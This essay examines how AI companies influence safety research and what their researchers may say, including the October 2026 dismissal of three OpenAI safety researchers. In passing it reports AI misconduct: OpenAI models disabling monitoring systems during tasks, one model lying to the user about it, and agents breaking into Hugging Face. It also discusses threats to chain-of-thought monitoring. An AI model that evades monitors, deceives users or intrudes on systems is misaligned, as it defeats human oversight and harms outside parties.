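In the selection model, students copy the most productive researchers. In a field where a few laboratories get most of the citations, students may instead copy the most visible researchers, so a company that publishes little can still have many imitators. But citing a company's paper does not always mean following its lead. A professor who tests an OpenAI model for racial bias will normally cite the paper that introduced the model, even if her findings are critical.

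Companies have become less prominent at several major conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author employed by a company has fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021.

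Other studies, by contrast, have found that company involvement is growing. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 28% of papers about language processing had a company author. At EMNLP, one of that field's main conferences, the share has risen sharply since 2016 to more than a third. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the share of papers involving collaboration with industry has risen in most of the AI subfields it studied.

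These results can all be right. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies could write more papers than before and still have a smaller share. Language processing is also the field where companies have the most obvious commercial interest. According to *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026), conferences on machine learning and computer vision gained a great many sponsors between 2015 and 2024, even though sponsorship across computer science dipped after 2020.

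Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products because AI is now so profitable, and that what they still publish may be essentially academic research. If so, company papers are a poor guide to what companies study. When a topic seems neglected, a company may be studying it privately, or its internal review may be stopping researchers from publishing on it.

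Co-authorship studies give little sign that companies are absorbing university research. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) analysed AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that company and university researchers wrote together much less often than if authors had teamed up at random. Universities still produced the most papers. Strauss and colleagues also found fewer joint papers than they expected.

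When companies and universities work together, the topics they study may not change much. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) identified 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Universities led most of the joint papers, and the joint papers' content did not differ significantly from that of other papers. This counts against the idea that company co-authors change which questions a project studies. But most of the papers had nothing to do with risk, and the companies with the most joint papers were Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba, with neither OpenAI nor Anthropic in the top ten. An analysis of content may also miss differences that matter here, such as whether a paper on chatbots blames the user or the product.

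### Company influence, fashion or cost

Industrial selection is hard to test with counts of this kind. If companies and universities publish on different topics, a critic can attribute the difference to commercial interest. If they publish on the same topics, the critic can say that the universities have followed the companies, as cardiologists without industry money eventually followed Morganroth. The theory fits both results, so neither is strong evidence for it.

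Bostrom and Yudkowsky's philosophy of existential risk is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the companies, think it shaped research inside them and eventually reached universities too, through centres such as Stuart Russell's at Berkeley. They also blame commercial motives. But if company and university researchers took their ideas partly from the same books, they could have arrived at similar topics without either group leading the other.

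Fashion probably explains much of the recent growth. The share of safety papers jumped soon after ChatGPT made language models famous and gave thousands of researchers the same new thing to study. OpenAI made ChatGPT, but it did not have to select any researchers for this to happen. A fashion can also stay within one community. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research, so a topic could become popular in one field and barely reach the other. Their data also give some reason to doubt that safety research has displaced ethics research. Of the papers they collected from 2020 to 2025, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety.

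Practical difficulty best explains what both groups neglect. A doctoral student can download an open-weight model and test it within days. But to find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it, she would have to follow users for months or obtain conversation logs that only the developer has. Interpretability is popular partly because it is easier to study. Delaney and colleagues point out that it does not require the largest models and lends itself to academic papers. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, yet only 6% of their generative AI papers touched on the high-stakes subjects that Strauss and colleagues searched for.

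Cost and company influence are partly linked, though. The quick measure of heart drugs was cheap, and it was also the one drug companies liked. AI companies can affect the cost of some research directly, because sharing their logs would make studies of deployed systems much cheaper. A company that keeps its logs private may push university research towards laboratory tests, even if it funds no researchers.

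Commercial interest is a better explanation where the two groups differ, as they do on accuracy, misinformation and bias. It is much less certain that AI companies have also changed what university researchers choose to study. None of these studies recorded which academics asked a company for money or model access and were turned down, so they can't show how companies choose whom to support. If cost is the main obstacle, keeping company researchers out of workshops would do little to change what universities study, but giving universities access to the logs might change it a great deal.

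## What company researchers may publish and say

Counts of published papers leave out the studies that a company blocked and the ones its researchers never started because they expected a refusal. In talks, panels and private conversations, too, listeners hear only what a company researcher was free and willing to say, and they usually can't tell how much is missing.

### Four limits on speech

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer discovers that her company's new model often hides its real reasons for an action. She wants to present this at a workshop, but her employer may treat the model's design as a trade secret or worry that the details would help hackers. Company reviewers may ask her to cut the most alarming graph from her slides, and she may fear for her job if she ignores them. She may also keep quiet even if nobody would punish her for speaking, perhaps because she doesn't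 want to embarrass her colleagues or thinks she can do more good by keeping her managers' trust.

These call for different remedies. A law against dismissing whistleblowers would help a researcher who fears reprisal, but not one who keeps quiet out of loyalty. Some secrecy is also desirable, since few people would want a company to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

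Secrecy is hardest to judge when the secret bears directly on safety. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Anthropic told its employees in October 2026 to share information with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The company made an exception for "model architectures", which it said had a high risk of leaking. A model's architecture is its basic design, and it affects how much of the model's reasoning people can read. Rivals could profit from knowing it, but outsiders need to know something about it to judge whether anyone can still monitor the model.

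### How companies review papers

Pre-publication review is a company's internal check of its researchers' papers and posts before release. According to Transformer, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to turn their research into products around 2022 and tightened control over what staff could publish and post. Their communications staff worried about papers that might frighten the public or help a competitor. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, but thought such insulation would probably be harder to maintain now.

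A former OpenAI employee, who remained anonymous for fear of professional retaliation, described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus". Policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything that might make OpenAI look bad. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not whether the research was sound. He said the process also influenced which projects people took on, because they saw little point in working hard on something they might never be allowed to publish.

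A made-up example shows how expected refusals could matter more than actual ones. A researcher has six months either to measure how often the company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or to make its answers clearer. She thinks the medical study would be worth twice as much to the public, but gives it only a 30% chance of passing review, against 90% for the clarity study. If a blocked paper is worth nothing, the expected value is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the medical study and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the clarity study. She therefore chooses the clarity study, and the reviewers never have to refuse the medical one. If her colleagues make similar choices, the company can truthfully say that it approves 90% of the papers it reviews.

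A blocked study may still be useful, since the company could use it to fix a problem without telling anyone. But outsiders would learn nothing from it, and blocking publication can mislead them even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose ten teams test a safeguard, and it works in five tests and fails in five. If reviewers hold back three of the failures, readers will see five successes and two failures and think the safeguard works about 71% of the time.

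It is unknown how often this happens. The account of the "enormous apparatus" comes from one anonymous person at one company, who gave no figures for refusals or abandoned projects. Companies also publish some findings that embarrass them. OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems during a task, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra lied to the user about it, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. But lawmakers and journalists were already scrutinizing OpenAI closely by then, and companies may be less forthcoming about problems that nobody outside has noticed. Google, for instance, disclosed its model's break-ins only after a newspaper had asked about them.

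### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

Fear of reprisal is easier to document because some of those involved have described what happened to them. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-published a paper that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that the paper enraged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that he then lied to other board members to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

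Toner has said that the board was already discussing whether to fire Altman, so the paper was only part of a larger conflict. Toner was also a director with a duty to oversee the company, and an ordinary employee who published the same comparison would probably have been much easier to remove.

OpenAI has also tried to limit what people say after they leave. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign its promise not to criticise the company. Such a promise goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids even criticism based on public information, such as newspaper reports.

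That year, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed an open letter asking for whistleblower protections (Knight, 2024, *OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation*). *The Open Letter*, an opinion piece from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, expressed disappointment that the signatories had written about regulations and non-disclosure agreements instead of bias, misinformation and loss of control over AI. A confidentiality agreement would not have stopped the signatories from discussing those dangers in general terms, but it could have stopped them from describing what they had seen at work, which is what outsiders most needed.

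Employees who talk to outside researchers also risk dismissal. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Zvi Mowshowitz finds it credible that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext and fired Aschenbrenner for taking his security concerns to the board. Geoffrey Hinton avoided such disputes by resigning from Google before he spoke out.

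### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and Balesni tested models for harmful aims. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Much of their work concerned the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes on an internal scratchpad before it answers. OpenAI has built models that do this since late 2024, and people can search the scratchpad for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions". Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

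#### The investigation

The Hindustan Times article describes how the dispute developed. In the summer of 2026, some employees at AI companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

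METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him over OpenAI's Slack and the encrypted app Signal.

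On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

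Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny ever giving such information to anyone outside OpenAI. They have described their dismissals to the Wall Street Journal and in posts quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and the Financial Express.

| Researcher | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
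|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels". | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice. |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets. | He never shared company secrets. |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive. |

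Korbak says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

#### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They said that OpenAI had been making up its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. They also asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for employees who work with outside safety organisations.

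OpenAI replied the next day. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decisions were related to safety concerns and said, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

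OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", but The Hans India noted that it published no details. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the company what the researchers had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissing them, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members wanted answers by 13 November.

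#### What the dispute can establish

The researchers have some grounds for suspicion. All three had recently expressed alarm in public, and Balesni and Korbak had been pressing OpenAI on the subject of the leaked story. Aschenbrenner's case also makes it easier to believe that OpenAI would use a leak as a pretext. But almost any company would investigate what looked like a leak of its most valuable designs, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that might have cleared the researchers. Hundreds of OpenAI employees, including the chief scientist, had signed the same call for slower AI development as Wang, so her signature alone can't explain her dismissal.

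Both sides could be partly right, since the three may have broken a real rule that OpenAI might have forgiven in colleagues who had caused it less trouble. To test this, investigators would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal to talk to outsiders. Balesni sounded unsure of the motive. He wrote that part of him wished it had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

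The dismissals could discourage other employees whatever the motive was. If OpenAI had said it dismissed people for discussing a particular design on Signal, their colleagues could have avoided that and kept talking to METR. Since they don't know what the offence was, the cautious ones may avoid outsiders altogether. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but such fear is a reasonable response to a vague rule with a severe penalty.

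OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that clear rules for talking to outsiders would be an early test. He acknowledged that OpenAI could have good legal and ethical reasons for not explaining its decision. OpenAI's first terms for embedded evaluators, set in November, were cautious. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

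Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face noticed the break-in by itself. But outsiders have no comparable way to discover that a company ignored a warning. According to the House Democrats, who cite the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The Democrats say OpenAI omitted these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter in August.

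### Evidence of open dissent

Many company employees criticise the industry in public. The largest example is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter on slowing AI development. Wang put the number of signatures at 1,386, and Korbak and colleagues say 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would mean these companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. Some of the employees who did not sign presumably disagreed with the letter, some never saw it, and others may have been afraid to sign. The number of signatures can't show how many fall into each group.

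The letter shows that many employees could say publicly that AI was moving too fast. It is weaker evidence that they could criticise their own employer, because junior researchers who signed were agreeing with company leaders who had also signed, and government action might slow their employer's rivals as much as their employer.

Some employees have gone further. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say it. Mowshowitz distrusts OpenAI's account of the dismissals but credits the company with letting its staff post a great deal. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and other safety researchers publicly supported Jacob Coxon after he resigned.

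#### The Palisade interviews

The nonprofit Palisade Research has recorded interviews with 22 people and published 12 of them, all with current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

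The interviews also cover why people stay or leave. Nanda said he would quit if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. In a discussion of whether the warnings were marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

These interviews are good evidence that employees of at least one developer can discuss extinction on camera under their own names, but they can't show what most employees think. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that safety staff are overrepresented and that those who agreed mostly had something to say. It also broadly agrees with Coxon's criticisms of the companies. The published interviews include no current Anthropic employees, only Ladish, who used to work there.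 Hubinger's public statements suggest that this is not because Anthropic forbids the subject.

Some employees still prefer to speak anonymously. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) reports that at least 24 sources at OpenAI and Anthropic voiced safety concerns to Axios in November 2026, and that some said executives were out of touch with the size of the risks. One unnamed researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Nanda and Balesni have said equally alarming things in public, but employees probably have more reason to stay anonymous when they criticise their managers or describe unreleased models.

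Employees therefore seem fairly free to say that AI in general might end in disaster. They have more to fear when they discuss a particular model, an internal decision or a manager by name, which are also the subjects outsiders know least about.

### Weighing agreement, criticism and silence

Bayes's rule can show how much a listener should learn from what a company researcher says. Suppose a company announces a new safeguard, and a listener thinks it equally likely to work or fail. The listener then finds out how one of the company's researchers responded. The second and third columns below give invented probabilities for each response, and the last column follows from them by Bayes's rule.

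| Researcher's response | Likelihood if the safeguard works | Likelihood if it fails | Chance that it works, given the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises it | 30% | 15% | 67% |
| Says nothing | 69% | 75% | 48% |
| Criticises it | 1% | 10% | 9% |

A company researcher's praise for a safeguard raises the listener's confidence in it only moderately, because some researchers would praise a safeguard they doubted. Criticism is much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would risk criticising a safeguard that worked. Silence is very weak evidence, because most researchers say nothing whether or not a safeguard works.

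Now suppose the company blocks all criticism, and everyone who would have criticised the safeguard stays silent. If the safeguard failed, 85% of researchers would be silent, compared with 70% if it worked. A listener who heard nothing from a researcher would still put the chance that it worked at 45%. The company would have removed the strongest evidence against its safeguard, and listeners could infer very little of that evidence from the extra silence.

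Different figures would give different results, and a real listener can often use the circumstances to make better estimates of the figures. A company researcher's agreement is stronger evidence when she could easily have disagreed. An Anthropic employee's claim that Anthropic's safety tests are sound is stronger evidence if reviewers would also have cleared a talk that called the tests inadequate. Agreement is also stronger evidence when it goes against her employer's interests, as when she supports a rule that would delay its next model.

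Criticism deserves the most weight when a researcher makes a specific claim about her own employer that others can check. An OpenAI employee risks much less by attacking Google's safety record than by attacking OpenAI's. But even sincere critics can be wrong, and people who have lost their jobs may resent their former employers, so somebody still has to check the facts.

Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because a researcher who is not allowed to discuss a model's architecture will decline to answer questions about it whether the design is safe or alarming. A workshop chair can learn more by asking what she is not free to discuss, and whether she has ever dropped a project because she expected the company to block it. She may not be able to answer the second question either, but the audience would then know not to treat the rest of her talk as a full account of what her company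 has found.

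## How far the two groups disagree about risk, and how joint statements are worded

Someone who suspects that a company researcher is holding back may turn to a university researcher for comparison. That only helps if she knows how far the two groups disagree. Surveys show a fair amount about what AI researchers think of the risks, but much less about whether their views depend on where they work.

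### What AI researchers think of the risks

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the project emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

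The main risk question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group gives higher estimates.

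The question set no deadline, and it covered more than extinction. A respondent could have counted a future, three centuries from now, in which people live comfortably under the permanent rule of machines. To find out how much the wording matters, AI Impacts asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. When three versions in the latest survey are combined, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

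Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts about automation. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Answers about extinction are more consistent, but they are still guesses about something that has never happened.

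The low response rate is another reason for caution. If researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 41% instead of 51%, which would weaken the result but not overturn it. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 survey, thought a difference of roughly that size was plausible because response rates had differed by about that much between groups such as academic and industry researchers.

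Selection bias can be far stronger when people choose to attend an event about AI risk. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a very similar question before the discussion began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. Organisers of AI risk workshops should therefore be careful about treating a show of hands as the opinion of the field.

Researchers who take the risk seriously don't agree on what to do about it. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety. More of them were worried about a present harm, AI's help in spreading false information, which 83% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern, than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, at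 46%.

These answers predate the break-ins of 2026. A poll by the trade publication Cybernews is more recent, but it covered only 103 published AI researchers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in early October 2026 almost 40% of them wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

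### Whether employers make a difference

The headline results of the AI Impacts survey combine university and company researchers. Its authors suspect that staff at frontier developers are under-represented, because these companies have been publishing less at the conferences used to recruit participants. Even a breakdown by employer would therefore mostly compare professors with the industry at large, and might reveal little about OpenAI or Anthropic.

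Other surveys have the same problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts from universities, industry, government and civil society to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The industry members included two people from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A bank that uses AI has different interests from a company that sells it.

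The 272 experts judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, which a bad enough cyberattack might cause without killing anyone, so this result is less alarming than it sounds beside the AI Impacts results. The experts assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers and to governments and other bodies that set rules. The panel was mixed, so this is not purely an academic opinion.

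The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and checks them against events, has come closer to comparing the two groups by regularly surveying a panel of AI experts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports an early finding that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. But these are the forecasts of only a few executives, who may also benefit from them when raising money, and their employees might agree with the panel.

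The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. The most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%. An average difference between company and university researchers would therefore be a poor guide to what any one expert thought.

Some of these disagreements are mainly about the more distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey of experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. They forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. All three groups expected tasks of three to four hours by the end of the year, but their median forecasts for when AI would manage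 eight-hour tasks were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

IDM reports that one of the institute's earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 3%. This is well below the AI Impacts median, but the tournament question had a deadline and left out disempowerment, so the two groups may disagree less than the figures suggest.

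Tech Brew (2025) reports on a survey in which AI researchers who worked in the industry were more in favour of allowing companies certain freedoms than other researchers were. This would be compatible with a finding that company staff are just as worried about disaster, since people who agree that a technology is dangerous can still disagree about how tightly to restrict the businesses that make it.

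#### How hiring and resignations distort the comparison

Even a survey that reached everybody could mislead, because people choose their employers partly based on their views. Suppose a company and a university each have 100 AI researchers. In both places, half put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and half at 2%, so both averages are 11%. Then 20 of the worried company researchers resign in protest and move to the university. The company's average falls to 8.75% and the university's rises to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A reader who saw only the final figures might think working for an AI company makes people complacent.

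Hiring can have the opposite effect. If the company instead recruited 20 worried professors for its safety team, its average would rise to 12.5% and the university's would fall to 8.75%. The same reader might then conclude that inside knowledge makes people more worried. Real developers both hire and lose worried people, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

People who leave AI companies don't always see more danger than those who stay. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Evan Hubinger stayed but echoed his concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The two seem to disagree mainly about where a worried person should work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticizes the extinction forecasts. She says scientific claims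 must be open to disproof and compares forecasts that aren't to religious arguments.

Some people fit in neither group, or in both. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, is now on its board, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Speaking for himself, he said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. A survey could count him as a former employee, an outside researcher or a company insider, and that choice would change its results for each group.

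*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several public estimates of risk from current and former company staff. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving's estimate was about 50%, with no deadline, and Hubinger's was more than 10% over the next decade. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they answer three different questions, and individual estimates like these are no substitute for a survey.

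University researchers' views vary as much. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building a deadly virus is harder than designing one. He compared building one to assembling Lego without instructions, where one wrong step ruins the whole model. His objection depends on knowledge of biology that few AI researchers have, whether they work at companies or universities.

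### What each group thinks of the other's research

Company and university researchers might agree about the danger and still not trust each other's work. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly to learn why so little of this research involves human participants. They did not ask the two groups to rate each other, but several interviewees brought up the subject.

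A manager at a non-profit complained that much of the evidence came from companies with "business incentives to give impression that the models they are producing are extremely robust". The manager also objected that everybody assumed the companies had the best scientists and must therefore be right. An academic who works on governance said companies that wanted rigorous research should become more academic, instead of relying on internal comparisons of how users respond to two versions of a product.

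According to a student on the technical side, academics get less respect in return. The student suspected that the AI safety community is somewhat prejudiced against universities because it believes much of the good research has come from elsewhere. Such prejudice would be unsurprising, since most academics ignored the field for a long time.

Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so the study provides very little evidence about what company researchers think of professors. That interviewee mostly criticized practices common in technical research, complaining of an "obsession with a single metric" and saying that people invented a scale from 0 to 100 and then treated it as a measure of goodness. Bo and colleagues also list this person among those who worried about the influence of commercial interests on research.

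The survey found a clearer division between disciplines. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated studies with human participants well above other methods for serious, current risks, with a gap of 0.74 points. Technical researchers also preferred these studies, but the gap was 0.32 points smaller. The disciplines largely agreed on how severe the risks were, including human extinction.

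Differences between disciplines complicate any comparison by employer, because frontier developers mostly employ technical researchers, while universities also have sociologists, lawyers and philosophers. If a professor of sociology and an OpenAI engineer disagree about whether a safety test proves anything, the sociologist might have had the same argument with a computer scientist at their own university. A fair survey would compare company engineers with university engineers. Bo and colleagues could not do that, since 71% of the people they surveyed worked in academia and, as they acknowledge, industry researchers were under-represented.

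### What people from both groups will sign

When company and university researchers write together, they have to find wording they can all accept. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence that calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

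The sentence doesn't mention companies or governments, so nobody who signed it promised to do anything. The Center for AI Safety says it kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found difficult. A list of demands would have started arguments about policy and probably put off some professors.

Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, could hardly have signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which the same non-profit published in November 2026. The two statements are compatible, since a person can believe both that AI might cause extinction and that Anthropic is making it more likely, but people will not sign a statement that blames them.

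Joint texts can include specific requests to companies, though. In the 2025 paper that Balesni and Korbak led, researchers asked developers, including some of their own employers, to make sure that people could still monitor models' written reasoning. Complying could have meant giving up a less readable design that worked better. OpenAI reportedly chose a less readable design for Astra a year later. Company researchers may sincerely support such a request but lack the authority to make their employers comply.

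#### The September 2026 paper on AI-driven research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) had to find wording for a much longer text, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which has 22 authors. Three work for companies: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Anton Korinek has posts at the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Twelve others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have university posts, and the remaining six work for think tanks and similar organisations.

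They ask what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Better systems would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would build still better systems. They suggest that AI could do almost all of this work, whereas people still did most of the work in similar feedback loops with past technologies.

Progress would speed up only if this workforce grew faster than new improvements became harder to find. Economists describe this balance with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

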